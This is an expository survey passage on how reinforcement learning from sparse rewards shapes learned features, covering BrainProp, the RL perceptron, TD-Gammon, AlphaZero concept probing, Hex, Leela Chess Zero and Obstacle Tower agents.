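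Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain uses backpropagation, because the brain would have to send a separate error to every connection. It does have chemical signals, such as dopamine, that spread widely and change when an outcome is better or worse than expected. Learning from these signals alone would be noisy, as it is with broadcast reward. In 2005 Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen proposed attention-gated reinforcement learning (AGREL), which adds a second signal that travels back from the chosen action and marks the units that contributed to it.

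The original method worked in networks with one hidden layer. Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain*, extended it to any number of layers. After the network chooses a class, the chosen output sends a feedback signal of 1 and the others send nothing. The signal travels down through the layers, and each connection multiplies it by its weight. Inactive hidden units block it. When the reward arrives, the network broadcasts δ to every connection, and each weight changes by

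Δw = η × (input to the connection) × (slope of the receiving unit) × (feedback to the receiving unit) × δ

The units here output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In the three-class example, when the network chooses class 1, the hidden unit receives feedback of 0.5 and the network broadcasts an error of −0.6. The product is −0.30, the same value as in backpropagation.

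The two methods agree because only one output has an error. Backpropagation multiplies δ by the weights along every active path from that output to the hidden unit and adds up the results. Since δ is the same on every path, the network can send back the summed products of the weights first and multiply by δ later. If several outputs had different errors, as they do when the network is trained on labels, a single broadcast number could not replace them.

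The method matches backpropagation of the chosen output's error when the feedback connections have the same strengths as the forward ones. It matches supervised backpropagation only if the network chooses every output once before updating. The need for equal strengths weakens the argument that the method is biologically plausible, because the brain's feedback connections are physically separate from its forward ones. In the 2018 version, both sets of connections receive the same changes, and earlier work on AGREL found that equal strengths can develop during learning. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the strengths match in the brain for columns of hundreds of cells, though not for individual neurons.

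The 2020 version, BrainProp, was tested on standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain small colour photographs. The MNIST network had three hidden layers and the others had eight. Each network chose the class with the highest prediction 98% of the time and otherwise chose at random, favouring higher predictions. The table compares BrainProp with supervised training. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

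| Images | Classes | Accuracy from reward | Accuracy from labels | Epochs from reward | Epochs from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.68% | 98.54% | 51 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.88% | 88.48% | 105 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.58% | 63.39% | 218 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 47.50% | 47.35% | 328 | 101 |

Pozzi and colleagues summarise their results as showing that training with reward takes 1 to 3.5 times as many epochs as training with labels, but one of their results falls outside that range. On CIFAR-100, a shallower network whose units each received input from only a small patch of the image took 229 epochs with reward and 43 with labels, more than five times as many.

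Even so, the slowdown is far smaller than the 170-fold difference in information that would apply if the network guessed at random among 200 classes, probably because it soon stops guessing at random. Once its top few predictions usually include the right class, it finds that class after a few tries, and each right-or-wrong mark carries more information. Pozzi and colleagues add that learning then concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong.

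Early training looks different from supervised learning. On MNIST, accuracy rose in steps, as if the network were learning the digits one at a time. This makes sense because nothing directly raises the prediction for "seven" until the network guesses "seven" for an image of a seven.

Pozzi and colleagues reported accuracy but not what the hidden units responded to. The features are probably similar to those of a supervised network, since the updates match backpropagation's for one output at a time, but equal accuracy doesn't establish that. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) asked that the paper make clear that the method handles only policies that select one output at a time. The reward also came immediately after every choice, so the experiments didn't test temporal credit assignment.

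### Local errors in later work

In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) trained networks on tasks with many steps without sending any error between layers. In their system, Artificial Dopamine, every layer predicts the return for each action and learns from its own temporal-difference error. The network averages the layers' predictions to choose an action. Each layer also sends its activity to the layer below at the next time step, so upper layers can still influence lower ones.

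Guan and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks, including five miniature Atari games. They compared it with DQN, a standard method that uses backpropagation to train a network to predict returns. It did about as well as DQN on Breakout, slightly better on Asterix and Freeway, and worse on Seaquest and Space Invaders. A single layer did worse than three on all five games, and widening it didn't noticeably help on the two games where it failed. The layers therefore built on one another's features even though no layer received another's error. Performance on Seaquest and Asterix collapsed without the downward connections.

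This doesn't show that purely broadcast reward works, because the system still calculates credit for individual units within each layer. A unit's weights change according to how much that unit contributed to the layer's prediction.

*Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (Wu and Ren, 2025) improved on this design by giving each layer a candidate action as an input and reading the predicted return from how widely the layer's activity varied. This version beat Artificial Dopamine on all five miniature games and DQN on some of them. Wu and Ren chose tasks with fairly small inputs because local methods still work on them, so the results don't show that such methods can replace backpropagation in large networks.

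Other recent systems keep some form of feedback from the choice. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) uses a deeper version of AGREL. It sets the error to −1 after every wrong choice, whereas BrainProp's error would be −0.6 if the network had predicted a reward of 0.6. Leon (2026), in *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning*, modelled a type of neuron common in the octopus and trained networks to classify MNIST digits and iris flowers from right-or-wrong rewards. After each choice, a second pass uses the same connections to send back the changes needed in the units' outputs. Each connection uses only local information, but the result closely follows the gradient of the error in predicted reward.

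### One reward for many decisions

Most tasks require more than one decision before a reward. If ten two-way choices must all be right, random guessing earns a reward in one of every 2¹⁰, or 1,024, episodes on average. Each episode's reward signal then provides about 0.011 bits of information on average, while labels for all ten choices would provide 10 bits.

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, analysed a mathematically solvable model of this situation. It has two single-layer networks, a teacher and a student. Both receive the same list of random numbers and answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. The teacher's weights are fixed and define the right answer. The student makes T decisions in an episode, and any reward comes at the end. In the basic version, it receives the reward only if all T decisions match the teacher's. The student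 is never given the teacher's answers.

After a rewarded episode, the learning rule multiplies each input by the student's answer to it and adds a small fraction of the result to the student's weights. This makes the student more likely to give the same answers again. After an unrewarded episode, the weights stay the same. The rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, and Patel and colleagues found the same overall patterns when they simulated the exact form.

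The student's skill depends only on the angle θ between its list of weights and the teacher's, treated as directions in space. The probability that a single decision is right is

P = 1 − θ/180°

At first the two directions are unrelated, so θ is about 90 degrees and P is one half. When the number of inputs is very large, the student's weights grow in the teacher's direction at an average rate proportional to

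(1 + cos θ) Pᵀ⁻¹

The factor Pᵀ⁻¹ is the probability that the other T − 1 decisions in the episode are also right. The student learns from a good decision only if all the others are right too. With T = 12, this factor starts at 1 in 2,048, when P is 0.5, and rises to about 1 in 12 when P reaches 0.8, roughly a 180-fold increase. Performance therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then rises quickly. Longer episodes make the flat period longer.

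Anderson attributed the slow start of his two-layer pole balancer to the time needed to form hidden features. But the RL perceptron, which has no hidden features to form, also has a flat learning curve that suddenly rises, so this pattern alone is not evidence that a network is forming them. Better evidence for Anderson's explanation is that his network without hidden units never showed the sudden rise.

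Starting with short episodes and lengthening them as the student improves can shorten the delay. Patel and colleagues derived the best schedule for this in their model. Easy examples play a similar role in theoretical work on the transformers used in language models.

A penalty for failed episodes also speeds up early learning, since the student then learns from almost every episode. But if the penalty is too large, the student can settle into poor performance. A student that gets 90% of its decisions right still fails about three-quarters of 13-decision episodes. In those failures about 11 of the 13 decisions are right, and the penalty discourages those along with the wrong ones.

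Relaxing the condition for reward has a similar drawback. If the student needs only 10 of 13 correct decisions, random guessing earns a reward about once in 22 episodes, instead of once in 8,192 when all 13 must be correct. Learning starts much sooner, but a rewarded episode may contain up to three wrong decisions, which the update also reinforces. Patel and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave faster early learning but worse final accuracy, which they call a speed-accuracy trade-off.

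Unlike in a maze or a game, the student's decisions in this model don't affect what it sees next. Its inputs also have no structure. Patel and colleagues therefore looked for the same trade-off in two video games.

In an experiment with Pong, a network with several layers was rewarded only if it kept returning the ball until the end of an episode, so longer episodes made the reward stricter. As predicted, agents with longer episodes learned more slowly at first. The evidence on final accuracy is incomplete, because training stopped before performance levelled off. By then, agents trained on 70-step episodes had begun to improve faster than those trained on 50-step episodes, but agents trained on 90-step episodes hadn't overtaken the others.

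The other game was a modified version of Bossfight, in which the agent moves left or right to avoid projectiles and earns a reward if it survives for 100 steps. Agents trained with four lives could survive several mistakes and learned quickly. Those trained with one life learned slowly but eventually did better. This matches the model, although the test gave every agent one life, the same condition the one-life agents had trained under.

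The Bossfight network had a single layer, so Patel and colleagues could display its weights as an image. The weights for the top third of the screen detected the enemy's position and kept the agent directly beneath it, where projectiles arrive vertically and are easier to dodge. Those for the middle third steered the agent away from projectiles, and those for the bottom third steered it away from asteroids at the edges. None of these objects had been labelled. The weights connect the screen directly to the agent's choice of direction, so the network does use them, but they don't show whether it would recognise an enemy or projectile that looked different. The strictness of the reward also affected what the network learned, as the agent trained with one life prioritised dodging projectiles more than the agent trained with four.

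## Backgammon and chess: concepts from the result of a game

In the RL perceptron, long episodes slowed learning because an untrained network almost never earned a reward. A program that learns backgammon by playing both sides avoids that problem, because even a game between two random players eventually ends with a winner. The program still has to work out what the result implies about a position forty moves earlier.

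Much of the evidence about the concepts this training produces comes from two programs. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi. Both learned by playing against themselves, but AlphaZero also learned from a search through possible moves, so the results of its games were only part of its training signal.

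### How a result reaches earlier positions

Backgammon players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving according to the roll of two dice. The first to take all their checkers off the end wins. A checker alone on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. There are 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so a program can't look far ahead and must evaluate positions accurately instead.

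*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how a neural network can learn this judgement. The network received the number of checkers of each colour on each point, passed this through one hidden layer, and output P, White's probability of winning. (The full system had four outputs, to separate ordinary wins from wins worth double.) The program chose a move by running the network on every position it could legally reach and taking the one with the highest P for White or the lowest for Black, so it had a critic but no separate actor.

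After each move, every weight w changed by

Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)(gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here α is the learning rate. Backpropagation computes gₖ, the effect of a small change in w on the prediction for position k. The first bracket is the temporal-difference error, with no discounting and no reward before the end of the game. After the last move, Pₜ₊₁ is replaced by the result z, which is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won.

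The second bracket is an eligibility trace, which Anderson left out of his pole balancer. It lets each error correct earlier predictions as well as the latest one, with the correction multiplied by λ (lambda) for each move back. Tesauro set λ to 0.7 in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 for the last position before White wins. The final error is 0.4, and it corrects that prediction at full strength, the prediction one move earlier at 0.7 of full strength, and the one ten moves earlier at 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03.

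The errors that reach position k over the whole game add up to

(Pₖ₊₁ − Pₖ) + λ(Pₖ₊₂ − Pₖ₊₁) + λ²(Pₖ₊₃ − Pₖ₊₂) + …

If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving z − Pₖ, so every position learns directly from the result. If λ is 0, only the first term remains, so each position learns only from the next prediction. If λ is 0.7, the sum pulls Pₖ towards a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on the next prediction, 21% on the one after, 14.7% on the one after that, and so on. The remaining weight falls on the result, and for a position fifty moves before the end it is less than one part in ten million.

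In any one game, the result directly trains only the last dozen or so positions. The network learns to evaluate opening positions over many games, as accurate predictions spread backwards from the end. Tesauro found that the network played well early in the game and worse near the end, even though opening positions are furthest from the result. He concluded that the choice of inputs and network design mattered more than this distance.

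### Learning without expert features

In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the raw board, with no information about what makes a position good. At the start, the weights were random and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 between competent players. The untrained networks won about 1% of games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems that played about as well as typical commercial ones.

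The best network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool. Tesauro estimated that human beginners win about 40% and experts about 75%. The network also won half of its 10,000 games against Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games, and its inputs included features Tesauro had designed by hand.

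A closer comparison is with networks that received the same raw inputs but learned from more than 15,000 positions labelled with experts' preferences. The best of them won 59.4% against Gammontool and lost to the self-taught network by 45% to 55%. Tesauro's explanation is that a network that imitates experts can get into complicated positions it can't handle, while one that learns from its own games at least gets practice in the positions its play leads to. This resembles Barto and Dietterich's example of the program that copies a skilled driver.

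Tesauro later added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and one of the resulting versions lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Those stronger versions are worse evidence about how networks form features, since people supplied some of the features.

The raw-board networks learned simple concepts first. Within a few thousand games, they hit blots, avoided leaving their own, and built new points. Subtler concepts took tens of thousands of games. Tesauro noticed that a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives each feature a fixed value regardless of the rest of the board, can express all the early concepts, such as "blots are bad". The later ones depended on context. For example, holding the seventh point is useful while a player still has checkers to bring home, because it blocks the opponent and provides a place to land, but it becomes a liability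 once the other checkers are home.

With its early, context-free evaluation, the network already played better than a typical human beginner. This evaluation probably also made the later concepts easier to learn, because when play is better, the result of a game depends more on the quality of the positions.

Tesauro displayed the weights leading into two of the hidden units to find out what they had learned. One had negative weights on Black's checkers that grew steadily along the track, a positive weight on checkers Black had taken off, and a negative weight on those White had taken off. He interpreted it as an estimate of Black's lead in the race. The other had positive weights on White's blots, on White checkers waiting to re-enter the board after a hit, and on points that Black held in the last six spaces before home. He interpreted it as a detector of Black's chances of a successful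 attack.

These are plausible interpretations but weak evidence. Incoming weights show what would activate a unit, not how much the network's evaluation depends on it, and these are only two of the 40 units. A lead in the race is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs, so a network could use it without any hidden units. The attack unit is a better candidate for a learned concept because a White blot is much more dangerous when Black holds the points around it, and a weighted sum cannot represent that interaction.

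### How much credit the game deserves

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the learning rule was not the main reason for TD-Gammon's success. They trained a similar network (20 hidden units and 3,980 weights) without temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. All weights started at zero. At each step, they added random noise to every weight and played the altered network against the original in pairs of games, using the same dice rolls within each pair. If the altered network won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the altered network's weights.

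This method, called hill-climbing, does not assign credit to individual moves or weights. Yet after 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best result was about 45%, which Pollack and Blair believed was similar to the level of Tesauro's early networks.

They gave much of the credit to backgammon itself. They played out positions from their network's games many times with different dice and found that each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides could still hit each other, so nearly every move could affect the result. In many other games, an early blunder leaves the loser with no realistic way back, which makes the rest of the game nearly useless for learning.

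They also credited self-play. Training against a fixed weak opponent went well at first but slowed as wins became routine, and training against a fixed strong one started slowly because wins were rare. A network that played against itself always had an opponent at its own level, so its chance of winning stayed near one half, where a win-or-loss result is most informative.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied by testing his early networks against Pubeval. They won 50.7% of games with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The 20-unit network is the closest match to Pollack and Blair's, and he calculated that its lead over theirs was equivalent to 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human tournaments, which is about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

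Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum, even though its network had hidden units. Pubeval consists of two weighted sums, one for races and one for everything else, and the hill-climbing network couldn't match it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With small weights, a hidden unit stays on the nearly straight middle part of its S-shaped curve, so the whole network behaves almost like a weighted sum.

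If Tesauro is right, backgammon and self-play can produce decent play with almost any learning method, but features that depend on context seem to need a method that assigns credit to individual weights. His evidence for this is indirect, and he acknowledged that hill-climbing might find such features if it ran for much longer. He had credited backgammon itself in his 1995 article, noting that the dice lead self-play into a wide range of positions and ensure that games end.

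### A target for every position

Chess has no dice, and Tesauro expected that a program learning such a game by self-play would need another source of randomness to avoid playing the same few kinds of game. AlphaZero's designers added randomness by having the program choose some early moves at random, in proportion to how promising they looked, and by mixing noise into the move probabilities. They also changed what the network learned from.

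AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The value output v predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the policy output p gives a probability for each move. Before every move in training, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation in the search follows promising moves to a position it has not yet evaluated, has the network evaluate that position, and passes the evaluation back along the line of moves. The search then runs more simulations through moves that lead to better evaluations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used 800 simulations per move in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

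The search produces π, the share of simulations that went to each legal move. Since π takes into account what happens several moves later, it is usually a better guide than p. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the game's actual result, and the second, a sum over every move a, pulls the policy towards the search's preferences. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search gave it 60% of the simulations, training raises that probability and lowers others. Like a label in the digit task, π corrects all the outputs at once.

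The result of a chess game, a win, draw or loss, carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information. McGrath and colleagues used up to 30 positions from each game, each with its own π, the search's probabilities for perhaps 35 legal moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same arrangement in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for go, where each training example combines a position, the search's move probabilities and the final result.

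This extra information comes from the rules of chess and from the network's own evaluations. The search can try moves on an internal board and find a checkmate that neither side plays in the actual game. AlphaZero's reward is as sparse as TD-Gammon's, but the search makes its training signal much denser. A concept in its network may have formed because it helps predict the result of the game or which moves the search will select.

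Even some of the game results depended on the network's estimates, because in 80% of training games a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. The program played the other 20% to the end.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players already use. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. The function scores material (the combined value of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, and combines these scores into a total. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins, control of open files and details of pawn structure.

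AlphaZero's network had 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer at many points during the network's training run of one million steps. They used positions from 100,000 recorded human games for the probes, but the network itself never trained on human games. They scored each probe so that 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than guessing or always predicting the average.

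Many concepts became readable during training, often from around step 32,000. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation was very low early on and began to rise after about 16,000 steps. By step 64,000, it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards.

Concepts also differed in which layers they appeared in. Whether a player could capture the opponent's queen became easier to read over the first several layers. This is partly because each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so a bishop's move across the whole board takes several layers to compute. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate became easier to read throughout the network, which suggests that the network was computing the consequences of the opponent's next move without the search.

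In a well-trained network, probe scores for threats and for differences in material peaked in early layers and dropped sharply in later ones. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented these concepts.

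As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained some probes on the raw input and others to predict random numbers. The random-number probes showed that success did not come only from having thousands of activations to choose from. A second training run gave very similar results.

A penalty in the probe's training also made it rely on only a few activations. This helps explain why the difference in piece counts became readable only as the network trained, even though it is a weighted sum of the inputs. Without the penalty, a probe could have computed the difference by adding up the pieces across the board's squares. Because the probe succeeded with the penalty, the network had probably come to represent the difference in a small number of units.

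The probes failed on some concepts throughout training. Many of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not represent these concepts, or the penalty may have prevented the probes from detecting them, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe would need to combine many activations to count them. Other concepts were easy to read from the raw board, so the probes' success on those was not evidence that the network had learned them.

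McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest from the real score. In all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because Stockfish searches further whenever pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for the capture. The network had learned a concept of "who is better" that is close to Stockfish's but suited to AlphaZero's search.

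### Material before king safety

To see which concepts mattered to the network's value output, v, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v at different stages of training from Stockfish's scores for those concepts. Material became important first, around step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about step 32,000, and space came later and counted for less. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books. The network's preference for standard openings developed mainly between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

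Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The version from step 32,000 handled material well but misjudged attacks on the king. Later versions evaluated these attacks increasingly well.

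TD-Gammon also first learned concepts that a weighted sum can express. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, suggest why networks learn about material early in chess. They trained smaller networks by self-play on boards of 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 squares. Early wins are mostly accidental, but a player with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to reach checkmate by chance. Material therefore predicts the result even when both sides play almost at random, while king safety predicts it only once the players are good enough to attack a king.

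On the smaller board, a material advantage became readable first, then a threat to the opponent's queen, then an available checkmate. Whether the player was in check never became easy to read, even though the network learned to draw almost every game, the correct result with best play. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is because the board allows so few moves that the network could play well without the concept. On the larger board, material advantage and available checkmate were already readable before training, so those probes revealed little about what the network had learned from reward.

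Networks trained on the same reward did not always learn to prefer the same moves. McGrath and colleagues compared four full training runs of AlphaZero on a standard opening called the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks strongly preferred to reply with a knight move called the Berlin defence, while the other two preferred a pawn move. The two replies are about equally good, so the results of games did little to favour either one during training.

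### Hex: the search finds a concept first

A network may not use a concept that a probe can read from it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a test of behaviour to its probing of an AlphaZero agent trained on Hex. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their two opposite edges wins.

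A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Lovering and colleagues used probes to test for nine such concepts at 21 points in training. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to a board game. The probes did considerably better on the real boards.

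For each concept, they also built 100 positions in which the agent would win if it used the concept correctly and lose if it did not. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that involve connecting pieces. The full program with search began passing these tests before the network's policy could pass them alone. The search seems to have found the right moves by calculation, and training then taught the network to choose them without search.

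This shows how a concept can form in a network whose reward is only a win or a loss. But passing the tests doesn't prove that the agent used each concept separately, because an agent that followed the single rule "block the opponent's nearly finished chain" would pass them all. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether the agent misplayed the positions in which it failed to recognise a concept.

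### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players might not have. They started from positions where two late versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves.

In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. If z⁺ₜ is a layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a rejected line, they looked for a direction c in that layer's activity such that

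c · z⁺ₜ ≥ c · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The product c · z measures how strongly the activity points in direction c, so c represents something more present throughout the chosen line. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose one that used as few activations as possible.

Most of the candidate concepts were not useful, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions with the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

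The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table shows the results without names, as Schut and colleagues reported them.

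| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn to a new square, so White can give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves for this concept at first, and two out of four after studying it.

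Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

All four players improved, but the sample was small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, so together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned its general style instead of particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

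Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's concepts differ from human ones partly because it has a different objective. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces than human players do. It also sometimes takes a slow route to a win where a person would simplify the game and finish quickly. Its training rewards a win in 140 moves as much as one in 40, whereas a person gets tired and has limited time.

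### Changing the activity inside a chess network

The same study includes a causal test of familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues found directions for strategic themes in a standard collection of chess puzzles, with 100 positions for each theme. They shifted the network's activity slightly in a theme's direction and checked whether it solved more of the matching puzzles. It often did, and directions that matched their theme more accurately on test positions helped more. This is good evidence that the network uses these directions when it chooses moves. They did not report the same test for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

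More causal evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that also learns from self-play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues, who applied activation patching to one of Leela's networks. This method replaces part of the network's activity with activity from a different board position and measures how much the output changes. In difficult puzzles, replacing the activity for a square where a piece would land later in the solution had an unusually large effect. Planning inside a network also appears in agents with no built-in search.

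Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the work with patching, probes and ablation (disabling parts of the network). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a network can compute something useful and still choose a different move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also studies a Leela network and breaks its activity into features, each active in only a few positions.

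Other well-known chess networks learned from recorded games, so they provide no direct evidence about the effects of reward. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews several studies of both kinds of network. Chess-GPT learned to predict the next move from written lists of moves, and in 2024 Adam Karvonen showed that it represents the board internally and uses that representation. Maia-3, which learned to imitate human players, has a component that suppresses aimless knight moves. Networks can therefore form chess concepts without reward, and finding such a concept in a network doesn't show how the network learned it.

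*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network trained on Stockfish-scored positions from human games. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Some of its apparently general chess knowledge may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. Self-play could produce the same weakness, since nearly all of AlphaZero's training games began from the standard starting position.

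Self-play can also fail to produce a concept that perfect play requires. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests whether AlphaZero learns to play perfectly rather than just well. It builds on a 2022 argument by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming experts, especially in games where both players have the same available moves.

One such game is nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. Removing a single object can turn a lost position into a won one. In chess, a rough count of the pieces helps to predict the winner, so training can start with that and refine it. Checking all but one of the columns in nim can still give the wrong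 answer, so partial knowledge of the rule is a much less useful starting point for training.

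## First-person games: how added reward changes what is learned

A chess network receives the exact position of every piece, but a network playing a first-person game receives only the pixels of the player's view and has to learn to recognise objects such as doors. Rewards in these games are often so rare that researchers add extra ones for progress along the way. These can speed up learning, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and they may change which features the network learns.

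### Doors without labels

*Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent in Obstacle Tower, a simulated building that the agent climbs floor by floor. Each floor is a random arrangement of rooms connected by doors, and the agent must find the door to the next floor before time runs out. Blue orbs give it more time. From floor 5 it needs keys for some doors, and from floor 10 it must push a box onto a marked area to open others. Lighting and decoration vary, so doors of the same kind can look different. At each step the agent receives a colour image of 168 by 168 pixels and eight numbers, which include the time left and the number of keys it holds.

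A follow-up paper, *Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021), lists the game's rewards. The agent gets 1 for entering a new floor or picking up a key, 0.1 for collecting an orb or going through an ordinary door, and 0 for every other step. The reward carries no information about what was in the image.

The image passes through two convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image, and then through two layers of 256 units. Clay's project page, *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, analyses one layer of 256 units in an agent that reached floor 8 on average. An algorithm sorted the agent's images into six groups based only on how similar the units' activity was. One group contained many images in which the agent was about to reach a door, an orb or a key. A second group mostly showed the agent walking through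 rooms, and a third mostly showed sharp turns and backward movement.

Clay also looked for the unit whose activity best matched the critic's prediction of the return. This unit's activity spiked when the agent went through a door to the next floor or earned some other reward, and many of the images that activated it contained doors and orbs. Doors and orbs look different but both bring reward, so "reward is near" probably describes the unit better than "door". It resembles the unit in Anderson's pole balancer that responded both to a falling pole and to a cart running out of track.

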